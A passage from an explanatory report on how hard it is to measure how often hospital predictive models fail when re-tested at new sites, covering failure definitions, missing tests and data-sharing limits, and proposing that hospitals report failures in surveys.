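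The definition of failure matters just as much. The veterans' score passes on overall accuracy or AUROC, but fails if the organisation can't tolerate a 4-point fall in the share of flags that are correct. A rule that counted every AUROC loss above 0.05 as a failure would reject a model that dropped from 0.95 to 0.89, even if the model still worked better than the doctors' previous method. It would also accept a model whose AUROC had been 0.60 from the beginning.

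Even with an agreed definition and a complete list, missing tests would leave the failure rate very uncertain. If 49.5% of the 84 re-tested intensive-care models lost more than 0.05, that is about 42 models. Anywhere from none to all of the other 488 might have lost that much at a new hospital. The share of all 572 that would lose more than 0.05 is then between 7% and 93%, unless one assumes that the re-tested models resemble the rest. Estimating reoffending among defendants whom judges never released poses the same problem.

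Attributing failures to training data is harder still. Most re-tests report only the two scores. To tell the possible causes apart, researchers would also need the individual records from both places, which hospitals are often unwilling to share for privacy reasons. Failures caused by labels that are biased in the same way in both places would be missing from the count.

Researchers could measure a failure rate for a narrower group, the predictive models that American hospitals test on their own patients. Most hospitals that use predictive models say they have tested at least some of them this way, so many of the necessary results may already exist. In the survey, hospitals report how many models they have tested, but not how many did badly. If they also reported how many fell short of a stated standard, and which standard they used, researchers could calculate failures as a share of the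 models tested.
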